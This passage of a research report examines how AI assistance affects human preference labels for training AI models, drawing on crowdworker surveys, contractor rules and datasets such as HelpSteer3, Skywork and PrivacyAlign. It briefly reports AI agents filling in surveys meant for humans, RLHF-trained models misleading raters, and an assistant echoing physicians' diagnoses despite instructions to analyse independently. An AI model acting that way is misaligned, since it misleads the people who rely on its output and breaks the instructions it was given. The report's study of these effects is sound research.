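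The researchers then gave 720 workers different instructions. For some workers, they also showed the abstract as an image or blocked copying and pasting on the page. The table shows the groups without either obstacle. The middle column shows estimates from a text classifier. The last column comes from a follow-up question, which the researchers asked after promising that the answer would not affect workers' pay or accounts.

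| What workers were told | Estimated AI use | Admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| To write in their own words | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Not to use AI, with a warning about monitoring | 24.0% | 3.0% |

The explicit ban reduced estimated use by less than four percentage points, which could be chance, but it reduced admitted use by almost 13. This suggests that a ban can discourage people from admitting AI use more than it discourages them from using AI. The evidence is thin because each group had only about 80 people. In the groups that couldn't copy and paste, more people admitted AI use with the explicit ban (9.1%) than without it (4.9%). Combining the ban with either obstacle reduced estimated use further, to about 16%.

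Across all the groups, the researchers identified 31 workers whose AI use was nearly certain, and only 11 of them admitted it. Raters may have more reason than these workers to hide their AI use, because a developer can fire them, as has happened to some AI trainers.

The ban may also have made the work worse. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human-written, the explicit request lowered the share of essential keywords that workers kept by 6.2%. Workers who would otherwise have used AI may have written weaker summaries without it, which would lower the average even if nobody else's work changed. The drop could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested four measures against two outcomes and found only this one significant effect (p = 0.009). If none of the measures had any effect, about 7% of such sets of eight tests would still produce a result this strong.

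Whether this loss matters depends on what the data is for. It would be harmful in a label about a safe dose, but in a study of how people summarize, the weaker summaries are the accurate data.

A newer experiment was less conclusive. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. On Prolific, they suspected AI use by four of the 50 people who took the standard version and none of the 50 they had asked not to use AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 50 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

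Xu and Malkin asked all 150 participants on Prolific whether they had used AI and told them the answer would not affect their pay. Nobody said yes, including the five people across the three groups whose own behavior looked suspicious. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks, 39% admitted using AI on the standard version, though some may have been clicking at random. Also counting people who showed behavioral signs of AI use raised the suspected total to 84%.

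When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Xu and Malkin don't report this figure for the standard version, so the block may not have caused the useless answers. Still, a rater who can't use AI may put in less effort rather than more.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which the share of responses flagged as having no human author also differed between platforms. It was under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied its detection tool, which outside researchers cannot check. The lead researcher thought the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

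An instruction can also affect the AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three AI systems that can operate a web browser to fill in their survey. Google's Gemini always refused. Anthropic's Claude completed the standard version in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers from people without AI help. With the same request, Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to seven out of 30. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey, they nearly always disclosed that AI had filled it in. Newer systems may behave differently, and a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot may never include the rule.

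### How far to trust a "no"

The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an earlier survey in which researchers promised about 800 Prolific participants that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a third said they had used AI on open-ended questions, far more than the 11.3% who reported any AI use to Sehgal and colleagues. The promise may have made people more willing to admit AI use, but the surveys also differed in their questions and participants, and none of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using AI after a similar assurance about pay.

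How much a developer can rely on a "no" depends on how common AI use is as well as on honesty. Suppose that raters admit a third of their AI use, close to the 11 in 31 whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught, and never report use that didn't happen. If raters use AI on 1% of items, then only about 0.7% of the labels they declare unassisted involved AI. If they use it on 30% of items, the share is

(30% × 2/3) / (100% − 30% × 1/3) = 22%

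The 1% comes from the chat logs, which cover many kinds of studies, and the 30% is roughly the rate for summaries in 2023. These studies give no comparable figure for preference labeling. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use AI on longer and better-paid tasks, which suggests that 1% is too low for expert comparisons of long answers. A developer who assumes that every "no" is true could be making a trivial error or a serious one, and would need a separate estimate of AI use to know which. The same uncertainty affects any statistical comparison of the two kinds of label.

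### When researchers accept AI help

Researchers who collect data from crowdworkers mostly reject a blanket rule on AI help. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, most of them in language technology and related fields. Of the 120 who described when AI help would be acceptable, 11.7% said never, 50.8% accepted it for some purposes, and 33.3% accepted it when the study was about AI use.

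Those who accepted some uses most often mentioned correcting grammar or polishing text (18.3% of the 120). Fewer mentioned factual tasks (8.3%), having people verify AI drafts (8.3%), and helping people working in a non-native language (5.0%). Some who rejected all AI help repeated the argument that there is no reason to pay people if AI output is good enough. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend strict limits for studies of attitudes or personal experience and controlled use for factual tasks, with a record of the help each worker received.

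The researchers answered questions about free-text responses, so their views apply more directly to a rater's written justification than to the choice itself. People worried about AI use were also probably more likely to respond. Both recommendations can apply to one label. For the paracetamol item, controlled use would apply to the dose and strict limits to the tone.

Respondents to the ICML survey had similar views, and in every group at least 93% would allow AI help with some part of reviewing. They most often supported using AI for editing, understanding the paper and reviewing related work, and were much less willing to let it draft reviews or judge a paper's originality. Many reviewers who had avoided AI themselves still supported some uses.

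Kim and colleagues then asked whether people's preferred policy would change if reviewers didn't fully comply. Only 29 of the 723 who answered said it would, and they disagreed about the direction. Some wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others wanted broad permission because an unenforceable ban disadvantages only honest reviewers. The trial can't settle this disagreement because it compared a ban with limited permission, not with unrestricted use. Other respondents suggested that the conference supply its own AI tool and log its use, which would reduce the reliance on reviewers' honesty.

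## What AI developers and preference datasets do now

Written rules for preference raters range from a ban on spelling tools to a protocol that requires AI on some items. Researchers at both extremes describe their labels as human, so a dataset's users may not know how much AI contributed to it.

### How a ban works for OpenAI's contractors

The strictest of these rules, in the OpenAI document that Cox obtained, bars people who review other contractors' work from using even Grammarly and AI translation. Neither tool tells the reviewer which answer is better, so a likely reason for the ban is that it is easier to enforce. A comment that Grammarly has polished can look much like one that ChatGPT wrote, so it would be hard to police a rule that allowed Grammarly but prohibited ChatGPT.

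Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. The rule's wording clearly covers asking a chatbot which answer is better, but it might not cover asking what a medical term means.

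OpenAI's reviewers also have to catch raters who use AI. The document tells them not to rely on detection software such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable. Instead, they look for an overall pattern of repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and very fast work. They are not allowed to tell raters why they suspect AI, because raters could then hide it better. This also makes it hard for a wrongly accused rater to respond.

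Most of these signs appear in a rater's writing. A rater who asks a chatbot for a verdict, waits a few minutes and then writes the comment unaided shows none of them. The ban is therefore easier to enforce on written comments than on preference labels. One contractor told Cox that people are let go for using AI "all the time", but nobody has published an estimate of how many labels still involve AI.

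A contractor who had worked for various AI companies described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Those labels were made without AI, so they comply with any ban on it, and a developer who checked only for AI use would accept them.

### Two versions of one rule in HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues describe a ban on language-model tools for HelpSteer3-Preference, but their published guidelines contain a narrower rule against "copying any AI-generated content". A rater who asked ChatGPT about the 6-gram dose and then scored the pair without copying anything would have broken the ban but followed the guidelines.

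The raters may have received the broader rule in some other way. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and both took measures to prevent the use of language models. Wang and colleagues don't describe those measures or say how many raters were caught. Anyone who treats the 40,476 pairs as unassisted is relying on the two companies' enforcement.

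Wang and colleagues had a legal reason to keep AI labels out of their dataset, as well as concerns about quality. They point out that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict the commercial use of datasets labeled by GPT-4. They wanted companies to be able to use their dataset freely, so they also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the original conversations with answers from other models. It's unclear whether the terms would also cover a score that a rater chose after reading ChatGPT's advice.

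Undeclared AI use could also do more harm because the researchers kept only the three of each pair's five scores that agreed best. If three raters had consulted the same chatbot, their scores would probably have been close together, and the filter would have kept them and dropped the two independent judgments. The high agreement that Wang and colleagues report (a weighted kappa of about 0.89) doesn't rule this out.

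Smaller projects face the same problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had people compare AI-written research plans. After an annotator in the pilot turned out to be using a language model, the researchers told their annotation service to enforce a strict policy against it.

### How Skywork's raters use AI

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, took the opposite approach. They work at Skywork AI and wanted to build better reward models by correcting preference data that others had already released. Their raters worked as follows:

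1. **AI models describe the pair.** They record the type of task, how objective the choice is and how controversial it is. They also list the qualities a user would want in an answer and write a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. **An AI checks some answers in advance.** If the choice is objective, a model may look at each answer separately and mark it correct or incorrect. The rater still reads the answer, but no longer has to question a chatbot about it.
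3. **The rater investigates.** Raters may use search engines and chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They must search the web to check facts, and they have an AI run any code to see whether it works.
4. **The rater decides.** Raters may not rely on AI entirely, and they are responsible for the final judgment. They also correct the AI-written description. If a rater can't tell which answer is better, the researchers discard the pair.

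Liu and colleagues say they "still consider this process 'human annotation'". By the definitions used here, the process produces assisted labels, and some of the assistance comes close to a suggested verdict. On the paracetamol pair, for example, a rater might begin with a note that Answer A is correct and Answer B is incorrect.

The guideline in the first step may influence raters even more than the verdicts do, because it affects what they value as well as what they believe. For the paracetamol pair, a model could write that accuracy matters more than tone, and the rater would then apply that standard. Raters can edit the criteria, but they start from the model's version. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following set criteria makes raters more consistent but may miss minority preferences. They had people check 500 of the descriptions, who rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average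 and found the objectivity label correct 87.4% of the time.

Raters don't have to record which tools they used on a pair under the protocol, so an outsider can't tell a label that a rater checked carefully from one copied from a chatbot. Supervision was probably easier than at OpenAI, though, because fewer than 20 trained people did the work, and some of them were the researchers themselves.

The protocol can also be criticized for relying on circular evidence. GPT-4o, for example, could help write the criteria for a pair and then advise the rater. It was also one of the models that labeled further pairs, using the raters' decisions as examples. Only the rater or another model could catch its mistakes.

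Those mistakes could have wide effects. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. These labels guided the automatic selection of 26 million pairs, an average of more than 200 per label.

### How much the tools helped

Liu and colleagues trained separate models on assisted and unassisted labels, which was not done in the critique and fact-checking experiments, but they trained only reward models. They started with a reward model that scored an average of 71.0 on standard benchmarks, which test whether it gives the better of two or more answers a higher score. They had the same raters label three sets of pairs under different conditions and trained the reward model further on each set.

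| What raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written description | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first two gains are hard to distinguish from chance. To check that the three sets were equally useful, the researchers trained reward models on them before the experiment, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. That is more than the 0.4-point gain from unaided raters and almost as much as the further 0.7-point gain from the AI-written descriptions. Differences between the sets are less likely to explain the 2.1 points added by the last step.

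It's unclear how much of those 2.1 points came from AI. Raters in the first two conditions had no web search, chatbots or detailed instructions for each type of task, and the full protocol added all three at once. A ban on AI that still allowed web search might have achieved much of the gain. A group with web search but no chatbots would have answered the question, but Liu and colleagues did not include one. Practice may also have helped if the raters did the full protocol last.

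The benchmarks may favor labels that AI has influenced. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 determined the "right" answers for part of RewardBench, a popular benchmark. GPT-4 also supplied ratings for RMB, another benchmark, although people checked the data. If raters who consult GPT-4o pick up some of its preferences, a reward model trained on their labels could score higher on these tests without judging answers any better. The suggested tags for vaccine conversations inflated AI scores in a similar way. This concern applies less to benchmarks that use math problems and code with answers a computer can check. Liu and colleagues report only an average across both kinds of benchmark for this experiment.

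They also labeled pairs they had already verified again, using different methods, and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Who made the new labels | Objective choices | Subjective choices |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and AI together | 87% | 77% |

This test favors assistance, because raters had made the original labels with AI tools available. Yet assistance raised agreement with those labels by only one percentage point on subjective choices, compared with six on objective ones. This fits the view that AI helps raters more with facts than with matters of taste. Assistance may still have changed the subjective labels, since people with and without AI could have disagreed with the originals on different pairs.

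The Skywork results therefore give developers a good reason to let raters check facts with tools. They offer much less support for letting AI write the criteria or help with questions of taste. The researchers also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy, so their labels include relatively few of the choices where AI influence is most worrying.

### Training without raters

If raters are going to consult AI, a developer may wonder whether to use raters at all. In another Skywork experiment, filtering preference data with AI models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human annotation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting reward model. This suggests the raters were worth paying for, although the AI models may not have had the same tools as the raters.

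Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results without raters. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic, and Wen had also led the study of raters whom RLHF-trained models misled. Their method doesn't ask a chatbot for its opinion of each pair. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a model that has learned only to predict text. Each possible set receives a score:

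score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − number of contradictions

The model calculates the probability of each label given the other labels, and α sets how much this part of the formula counts. For example, if the other labels favor accurate answers, the label "A is better" on the paracetamol pair becomes easier to predict. Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all the same, so the second part of the formula penalizes contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and also B better than A.

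There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method starts with a few random labels, often eight. It repeatedly picks a pair, gives it the label the model considers most likely, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the label anyway, but less often as the search continues.

The researchers used a faster version of this method to label 5,000 pairs with the model underlying Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on the same pairs with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products, then used each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants did about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on math and code.

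The tie is weaker evidence against raters than it appears, because another reward model (the one for Claude 4 Opus), rather than users, scored the two assistants' answers. When the researchers tested the Sonnet reward models directly on RewardBench, the one trained on human labels did better on average. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, it was right 66% of the time, while most of the others did little better than guessing.

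The method also can't discover preferences that the model doesn't already predict people will have. When the researchers invented a person who always prefers poems that mention the sun, the method predicted that person's choices no better than chance. Real users' tastes are less arbitrary, but developers collect preference labels partly to learn where people differ from a model's predictions. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

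The researchers did find one case in which the method beat ordinary human labels. On pairs of answers from a public dataset called Alpaca, a model trained on the method's labels agreed with the majority opinion of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from one person per pair. The method could therefore replace one hurried rater, but the researchers still needed human judgment to measure how well it worked.

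### Help that arrives after the first answer

Developers may particularly want human judgment on privacy, because people's expectations help determine what counts as a violation. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for collecting human labels, but it also gave its raters AI help. The 599 raters, recruited through Prolific, compared messages and other actions by AI assistants that had access to private information. They marked whether each response revealed something sensitive or left out something relevant, chose the better response and explained why.

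Raters saw an AI-written comparison only after submitting all of this. It listed the information in each response and noted what appeared in only one. The researchers had told the AI not to judge privacy or relevance, and they warned raters on the screen that the comparison might be wrong and encouraged them to disagree with it. Raters could then change any part of their answer. This design keeps the AI from influencing the first answer but still lets raters correct oversights.

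Even a neutral list can change a rater's final label by drawing attention to something. On a sample screen, two drafts of an email tell a school about a child's vision test. The AI comparison lists the school nurse as an extra recipient of one draft, and the rater counts this as a leak in the final label. Readers can't tell from the label whether the rater had noticed the nurse before seeing the comparison.

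Tamber and colleagues could measure how often the AI changed a preference if they kept each rater's first answer. They list what each annotation contains, including the preference, the labels for leaks and omissions, and the written explanations, but the list has no separate entry for the first answer. Without that record, the agreement between raters would also be harder to interpret. Raters agreed on 78.1% of preferences, but everyone who judged an item could revise their answer after seeing the comparison.

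### What the public can find out

AI can also affect a dataset before and after people rate it. In PrivacyAlign, three AI models screened the response pairs, keeping a pair only if all three agreed that at least one response leaked information and a majority agreed on which response was better. People therefore never judged the pairs on which the models were most divided. After the rating, another model flagged poor written explanations, and the researchers removed raters whose work they confirmed was bad.

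| Dataset | AI before the rating | AI during the rating | What happens afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, by Wang and colleagues | Partly automated filter for unsafe items | Ban on language-model tools | A fixed rule drops outlying scores |
| Skywork, by Liu and colleagues | Writes criteria and checks some objective answers | Search engines and chatbots allowed | AI labels more pairs, with raters' labels as examples |
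| PrivacyAlign, by Tamber and colleagues | Chooses pairs on which AI judges mostly agree | Comparison shown after the first answer | AI flags poor explanations, and people review them |

All three groups of researchers describe the raters' labels as human annotation. A person did make each final choice, but the term covers both raters who worked alone and raters who started with an AI's verdict. None of the three published descriptions mentions marking each label to show whether the rater used AI, so someone who wanted to train separate models on the assisted and unassisted labels would have no way to tell them apart.

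These projects are unusually open. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is also unknown. Some of this secrecy is contractual because, according to Lambert, label suppliers' standard terms often prohibit customers from releasing the labels.

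A developer who buys labels may not know much more than the public about how often AI was used to make them. Mercor's statement to Cox describes a rule and a punishment, and Wang and colleagues mention their suppliers' precautions without giving details. Neither gives an estimate of how many labels involved AI despite the ban, although surveys of peer reviewers and crowdworkers suggest that some people ignore such rules. To find out, a developer would have to ask the supplier for a record of AI use on each item, or collect one through its own rating tool.

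## Designs that permit assistance and record it

For tasks about facts, Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to first tell workers which uses of AI they allow, with concrete examples of permitted and forbidden uses. Workers then report what they did, and researchers record the tool, the kind of help and how far the worker relied on it. Researchers may also log activity on the page, but Velutharambath and colleagues want the logs used to interpret responses rather than to exclude them. An analyst can then check whether a finding holds at different levels of reported help.

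The advice concerns free-text answers, and preference labels need examples closer to the boundary between permitted and forbidden questions. For the paracetamol pair, a developer could permit "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" and forbid "Which of these answers is better?" "Is the dose in Answer B safe?" is harder to classify because it is a factual question, but the reply nearly settles the comparison. The developer should explicitly permit or forbid such questions in the instructions, which ICML's policy does not do.

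### A record for one label

The invented record below describes a rater who answers first and then sees a quotation in the rating tool.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Pair 417 (paracetamol), with Answer B on the left |
| Rater | R-112, a code instead of a name |
| Assignment | Help after the first answer, chosen by lottery with a 1 in 6 chance |
| First answer | B slightly better, at 10:02:40 |
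| Tool and version | Evidence tool 2.3, with the name and date of the model behind it |
| Content on screen | One leaflet sentence giving the 4-gram limit, with no reasoning or verdict |
| Viewing time | 10:02:42 to 10:03:15 |
| Final answer | A much better, at 10:03:50 |
| Rater's report | No outside AI; used the quotation for the dose only |

A single box marked "AI-assisted" would omit the most informative part of this record, the rater's switch from B to A. If the developer later finds that the tool quoted the wrong leaflet, having the exact text lets it find every label given after that quotation appeared and collect those labels again. The version matters because a model update halfway through a project can change the help without visibly changing the tool.

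The viewing time is weaker evidence because it shows only that the sentence was on the screen for 33 seconds, not that the rater read it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found patterns in people's mouse and keyboard activity as they worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. People who relied on it too much kept going back to its responses, while those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the response. These are tendencies across people, so a developer can use them to compare versions of a tool but not to determine what a rater did on one item.

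The rater's report covers AI use that the tool can't record, and the wording of the request affects what people write. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) analyzed 13,867 statements in which computer scientists disclosed their use of AI in research papers. One statement appeared word for word in 95 papers submitted to the same conference. It was thorough, but researchers had probably pasted it in to satisfy the disclosure policy. At that conference, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing text, a use that researchers in a separate survey thought rarely needed disclosure.

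Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template that lists important tasks and has authors state whether they used AI for each. A rating tool could include a few similar questions, such as whether the rater used AI to look up a fact, criticize an answer or judge which answer was better. Fewer than half of the 109 researchers in the survey wanted a disclosure to name the AI model. The name matters more in a preference dataset, because labels that depend on the same model can share its mistakes.

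### Four ways to organize the work

A complete record describes what happened on an item, but by itself it can't show what the rater would have chosen without help. Whether the developer can infer that depends on how they decide who gets help and when.

| Design | What the developer can learn | What remains unknown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of tools, with self-report | Which tools and uses raters admit to | Unreported use, and whether the help changed any labels | Little money, but reports that are hard to check |
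| Supplied assistance, with automatic logging | What appeared on the screen for each label | What the rater would have chosen without it, and any use of outside tools | Building and running the tool |
| Random assignment of items to assisted or unassisted rating | The average effect of offering the help | Which particular labels it changed | Some items go without useful help |
| Locked first answer, then help, then a second answer | Which labels changed, and in which direction | What the rater would have chosen with help from the start | Extra time, and possibly careless first answers |

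If raters choose when to use assistance, comparing assisted with unassisted labels can be badly misleading, even if every rater is honest. Suppose that raters working alone are right on 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. A chatbot raises their accuracy on hard items to 60%, and they use it only on those. The assisted labels are then 60% accurate and the unassisted ones 90%, so a developer might conclude that the chatbot lowers accuracy when it raises it. Supplied assistance has the same problem if raters decide when to open it.

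Random assignment removes this problem because hard items are equally likely to be assisted or unassisted. It works best if each rater judges both kinds of item, so that differences between raters don't distort the comparison. But a rater who reads the leaflet on one item will remember the 4-gram limit on the next, even if the tool shows nothing there. The developer can reduce this carryover by assigning whole topics, so that a given rater judges all the paracetamol items with help or all of them without. A rater who wants the tool on an unassisted item may also ask an outside chatbot, which would make the supplied help look less influential than it is.

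Of the four designs, only the locked first answer records the same rater's judgment of the same item before and after assistance. Some raters would change their minds on a second look even without assistance, so the developer also needs some items that raters answer twice without seeing anything new.

### What answering first does to the second answer

Many designers ask people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion because they expect this to reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential test. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

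When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the other three designs. The difference was small and not statistically significant for the full answer, which included the replacement (30% against 26%). Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs and found no significant differences among them, so the result doesn't specifically support having participants answer before they see the AI's suggestion.

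The protection was also incomplete. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three designs and 8% for people shown suggestions immediately. A developer who wants an unassisted label has to keep the first answer, because the AI still heavily influences the second.

Later studies had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's estimates agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. Answering first did not slow them down. However, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they ignored some good advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of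 this kind failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases, showing them an AI's analysis either before or after they answered. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference. Answering first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is very good, as it was here.

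In the same trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An assistant in a rating tool may likewise agree with the rater's first answer if it receives it, so the tool should prepare its evidence without access to that answer.

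The closest evidence for judgments without a correct answer comes from a shopping study, *First Impressions* (2026), in which people read an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary affected their opinions more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same effect in either order. Participants didn't commit to an opinion between reading the two, but the result supports letting raters read both answers before they see any AI output.

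Annotators already work this way on some projects. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled what short texts revealed about their speakers and saw a model's labels only after giving their own. The model identified some clues they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

Locking a rater's first answer preserves an unassisted label, provided the rater uses no outside AI. Whether it improves the final label depends on how good the assistant is.

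### Getting a careful first answer

Raters who know that help is coming may answer carelessly the first time. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, designed a task to discourage this. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, with advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. After seeing the AI's choice, workers could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's, but they could not pick a third category, so a careful first answer was worth the effort.

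This rule has no effect when there are only two options, because keeping one's own answer or taking the AI's already covers both A and B. A developer can instead make the first answer matter by giving help afterward on only some items, without letting raters know which, so that any first answer may be the final one. The developer can also grade first answers on items that have reference labels.

### Why a rater would report honestly

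Raters have good reason to expect punishment for using AI. Velutharambath and colleagues asked 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their data how they had responded. 38.6% had rejected submissions, the same share had blocked workers, and 15.9% had withheld payment. Only 27.3% had kept the responses and labeled them as possibly AI-generated. Cox reported that OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs for using AI.

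A developer that fires people for using AI can't expect them to report it. Leaving conscience aside, it pays a rater to admit having used AI only if

penalty for admitting it < chance of getting caught × penalty if caught

Suppose a contractor expects to earn another $1,000 from a project and has a 5% chance of being caught and dismissed for hiding AI use. Hiding it costs $50 on average. If admitting it also means dismissal, the contractor loses the full $1,000. Even if the penalty for admitting it were only a $60 deduction, the contractor would lose less on average by staying silent. Some raters will report their AI use anyway out of conscience, but the dataset would then contain reports mainly from the most scrupulous people.

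Raters should face no penalty for reporting permitted help. Forbidden help is harder to handle. If the developer pays in full for items that raters admit delegating, they can earn money without working, but any deduction encourages them to hide it. One compromise is to pay for occasional admitted lapses, replace those labels, and move frequent delegators to other tasks. Frequent delegators would still have a reason to conceal their delegation.

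Removing formal penalties may not be enough, because people also worry about how their use of AI looks. Almog randomly varied whether the person evaluating workers for further jobs could see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. When the evaluator could see this, workers switched on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy was 76.4% instead of 79.1%. This happened even though Almog had told them the evaluator would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their good track records didn't help either.

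The workers' fear had some basis. Almog later had some of them rate one another, with pay that depended on choosing accurate partners. They still marked people down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. In Almog's model, a worker takes the AI's advice when

confidence in own answer < accuracy of the AI − penalty for switching

where the penalty is in units of wrong answers. With an AI that is right 85% of the time and a penalty of about a third of a wrong answer per switch, the threshold is 0.85 − 0.33 = 0.52. A worker who is 60% sure would therefore keep an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's. The actual drop in switching was modest, so most workers probably feared a smaller penalty than this.

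Both groups knew that the tool tracked their switches, but they differed in who could see the result. A developer can keep detailed logs but withhold data on each rater's reliance on AI from the managers who decide on pay and contracts. Those managers could still see accuracy on items with reference labels, while analysts could work with coded identities.

Disclosing AI use can also reveal personal information. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who reports help with translation may reveal that they are not a native English speaker, which could bias reviewers against them. They suggest hiding such disclosures during review. A rating project could likewise hide reports of language help from the people who check a rater's work. It should also log activity only in its own tool, since logging everything on a contractor's computer could capture private messages.

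Mohapatra and Pruthi note that an advance disclosure of AI use can serve as evidence if detection software later wrongly flags the work. For example, a rater who reported using AI to polish a comment could point to that report if a reviewer finds the comment suspicious. This protects raters only if their project permits the help they reported.

### Whether permission invites delegation

Critics argue that permissive rules make delegation too easy. A rater who may ask a chatbot about a dose already has it open and can get a verdict by typing one more sentence. The resulting label looks the same, and only the rater knows whether they asked about the dose or for the verdict first. This is a strong objection to letting raters choose their tools freely, and the ICML reviewers who went beyond their permissive policy illustrate the problem.

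The objection is weaker against assistance that the developer supplies, because the developer can build a tool that shows quotations, gives no verdict and accepts no questions. The developer can then forbid every other AI tool, which is simpler to explain than a rule about which questions raters may ask. Raters who want to check a fact then have less reason to break the rule, but those who want to finish sooner have as much reason as before, since quotations slowed the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study.

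To catch the second group, a developer needs a check that works on choices as well as on writing. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that needs no reference labels. The developer has AI models label the same items, then measures how much raters agree beyond what the AI labels explain. Suppose the AI picks Answer B on a hundred pairs. Two raters who copy it will both choose B every time, so the AI labels fully explain their agreement. If they read the answers instead, they will sometimes both choose A, for example because they noticed the same dosage error, and the AI labels don't explain that agreement.

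The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced datasets, but its guarantees hold only under certain conditions. It is less reliable for preference judgments, because honest raters with different tastes may agree no more than the AI labels predict, and would then look like cheats. A developer could use a rater's score over many items to award bonuses or choose whose work to check, but it would be poor grounds for firing anyone.

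### A plan for 10,000 comparisons

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers and a tool that quotes reliable sources without giving a verdict. Before looking at the answers, the developer sorts the questions by a written rule. A question counts as factual if a named source could settle an important point in the reply, as a medicine leaflet could for a question about paracetamol. The rest depend mainly on taste, such as how to word a condolence message. The developer then assigns the items at random within each type.

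| What the rater gets | Factual questions | Questions of taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations from the start | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| No help | 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| No help, then quotations after a locked answer | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Most factual items get help because quotations are most likely to correct mistakes there. Most questions of taste get none because AI suggestions strongly shifted the crowdworkers' tags in the vaccine experiment. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists, or people with ties to the community they are judging, might resist such suggestions better. The developer could test this by assigning such people some of the 500 taste items that get late help.

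The conditions in the last two rows of the table start with the same screen, so raters can't tell whether help will follow. On 300 of the items without help, raters also give a second answer without being shown anything new. Specialists check the facts on 600 of the factual items, 200 from each row.

Suppose that an unassisted rating takes five minutes, a rating with quotations six, a second answer after quotations two, and a plain second look one. The whole plan then takes

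4,000 × 6 + 4,500 × 5 + 1,500 × 7 + 300 × 1 = 57,300 minutes

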